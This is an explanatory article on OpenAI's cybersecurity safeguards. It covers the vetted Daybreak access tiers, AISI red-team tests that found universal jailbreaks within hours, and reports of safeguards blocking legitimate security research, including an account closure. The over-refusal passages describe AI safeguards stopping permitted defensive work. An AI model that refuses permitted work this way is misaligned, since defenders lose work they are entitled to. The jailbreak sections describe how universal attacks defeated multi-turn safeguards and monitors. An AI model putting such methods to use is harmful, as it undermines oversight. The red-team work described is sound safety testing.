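Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity defenders, relaxes the limits for people the company has vetted. Individuals can verify their identity, and organisations can apply for their staff. Individual members must also turn on stronger account security to use the Daybreak Blue tier. This matters because anyone who took over a vetted account would get its privileges.

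OpenAI measured how many defensive tasks each model completed with and without Daybreak Blue. These figures concern the models together with their safeguards.

| Task | Sol, standard | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code to prove that a flaw is exploitable | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Authorised test attacks | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

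With Daybreak Blue, both models also completed every task in finding, analysing and patching flaws. The table shows how much work the standard safeguards prevent. Companies often need proof that someone could exploit a possible flaw before deciding what to repair first, and standard Astra almost never supplied that proof.

Under Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a wider set of advanced cyber requests, many of them outside the tier's purpose. A further tier, Daybreak Red, provides a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* (2026) reports that this model completed 95% of advanced requests in OpenAI's internal test, compared with 1.5% for standard Sol.

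The equivalent programme for biology admits only organisations. OpenAI checks the institution and the intended use, and it still monitors approved users and blocks the most dangerous requests.

Vetting adds information that a message can't contain, but it helps only if the check is sound and the person using the account is the one OpenAI vetted.

### The time needed to find a universal jailbreak

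AISI's tests offer an outside measure of what stronger safeguards have achieved. In December 2025, the institute reported that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had increased about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours (UKTN, 2025). The increase took place over several generations of models, and every system AISI tested still had some weakness, according to Computer Weekly. *State of Jailbreaks*, by Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, reports that the team broke the safeguards of every leading model it tested but needed far more engineering to do so.

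OpenAI's cyber safeguards did not clearly increase the time needed to jailbreak its models in 2026. According to The Decoder, AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also describes an attack on an unnamed model, in which the testers' software sent thousands of prompts until the model complied.

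AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI made repairs between them. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding flaws and developing exploits, apparently without making it less capable. OpenAI most wanted to prevent this kind of attack. It had reasoned that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that needing a new jailbreak for each turn would soon become too much work for an attacker. A universal jailbreak removes the need to find a new one each turn. By the launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

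AISI had large advantages over an ordinary attacker in these tests. It could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An outsider would probably need much longer and would risk losing accounts. But once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, others can copy it in minutes until the provider fixes the weakness.

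The times also come from different models, subjects and test conditions, so they don't form a single trend. They suggest that the layers have made jailbreaking, once trivial, require skill, but that a determined expert team can still do it in a day. OpenAI reports no AISI jailbreak test in its account of Astra's safeguards, so it is unclear whether AISI would have needed longer to defeat Astra's stronger refusals.

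### Interrupted work and a closed account

Before the release, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it intended in the long run. Extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security, tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, and long jobs by AI agents. Some of these interruptions come from a separate control that monitors the model itself for unauthorised actions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI also acknowledged that limiting Astra's cyber abilities would prevent public agencies and businesses from doing some of their work on repairing weaknesses.

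A security researcher who uses the name log4j said that OpenAI had closed their account on 23 October 2026. About two days earlier, the researcher had posted about gaining full control of their own Samsung television to find out what data it collected. According to CafeF, OpenAI's email gave only "Cyber Abuse" as the reason and included a button for appeals.

The researcher says they never used OpenAI's models to find or exploit flaws, and only took apart software on their own machine to see how it worked (reverse engineering). They say the closure cost them about $500. These claims come only from the researcher. The closure may have been unrelated to the television. The post announcing it did not mention the television, and OpenAI had not confirmed by 28 October which activity it had flagged, according to Kiến Thức.

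IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports that OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni responded to complaints about the programming tool Codex by saying users should not lose their accounts just for reverse engineering. He called the blocks largely accidental and said OpenAI was fixing them. His reply supports the general complaint that the safeguards block honest work, but it doesn't establish what happened to this account.

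One other user said that OpenAI had rejected an appeal in less than an hour with a standard letter, while another said that the company had restored an account about 20 minutes after repeated appeals. Nobody has verified these stories, and OpenAI has not published figures for such closures. OpenAI concedes in the system card that account penalties are "a coarse tool" where the same skills serve attack and defence, and it offers the vetted programmes as the remedy. It is unclear whether log4j had applied to one.

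Matt Brown, a security consultant, said similar restrictions had encouraged him to invest in his own hardware and other models. He used GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank. If other researchers do the same, OpenAI will lose legitimate customers. Attackers can also switch to these models, where OpenAI's monitors and bans have no effect.
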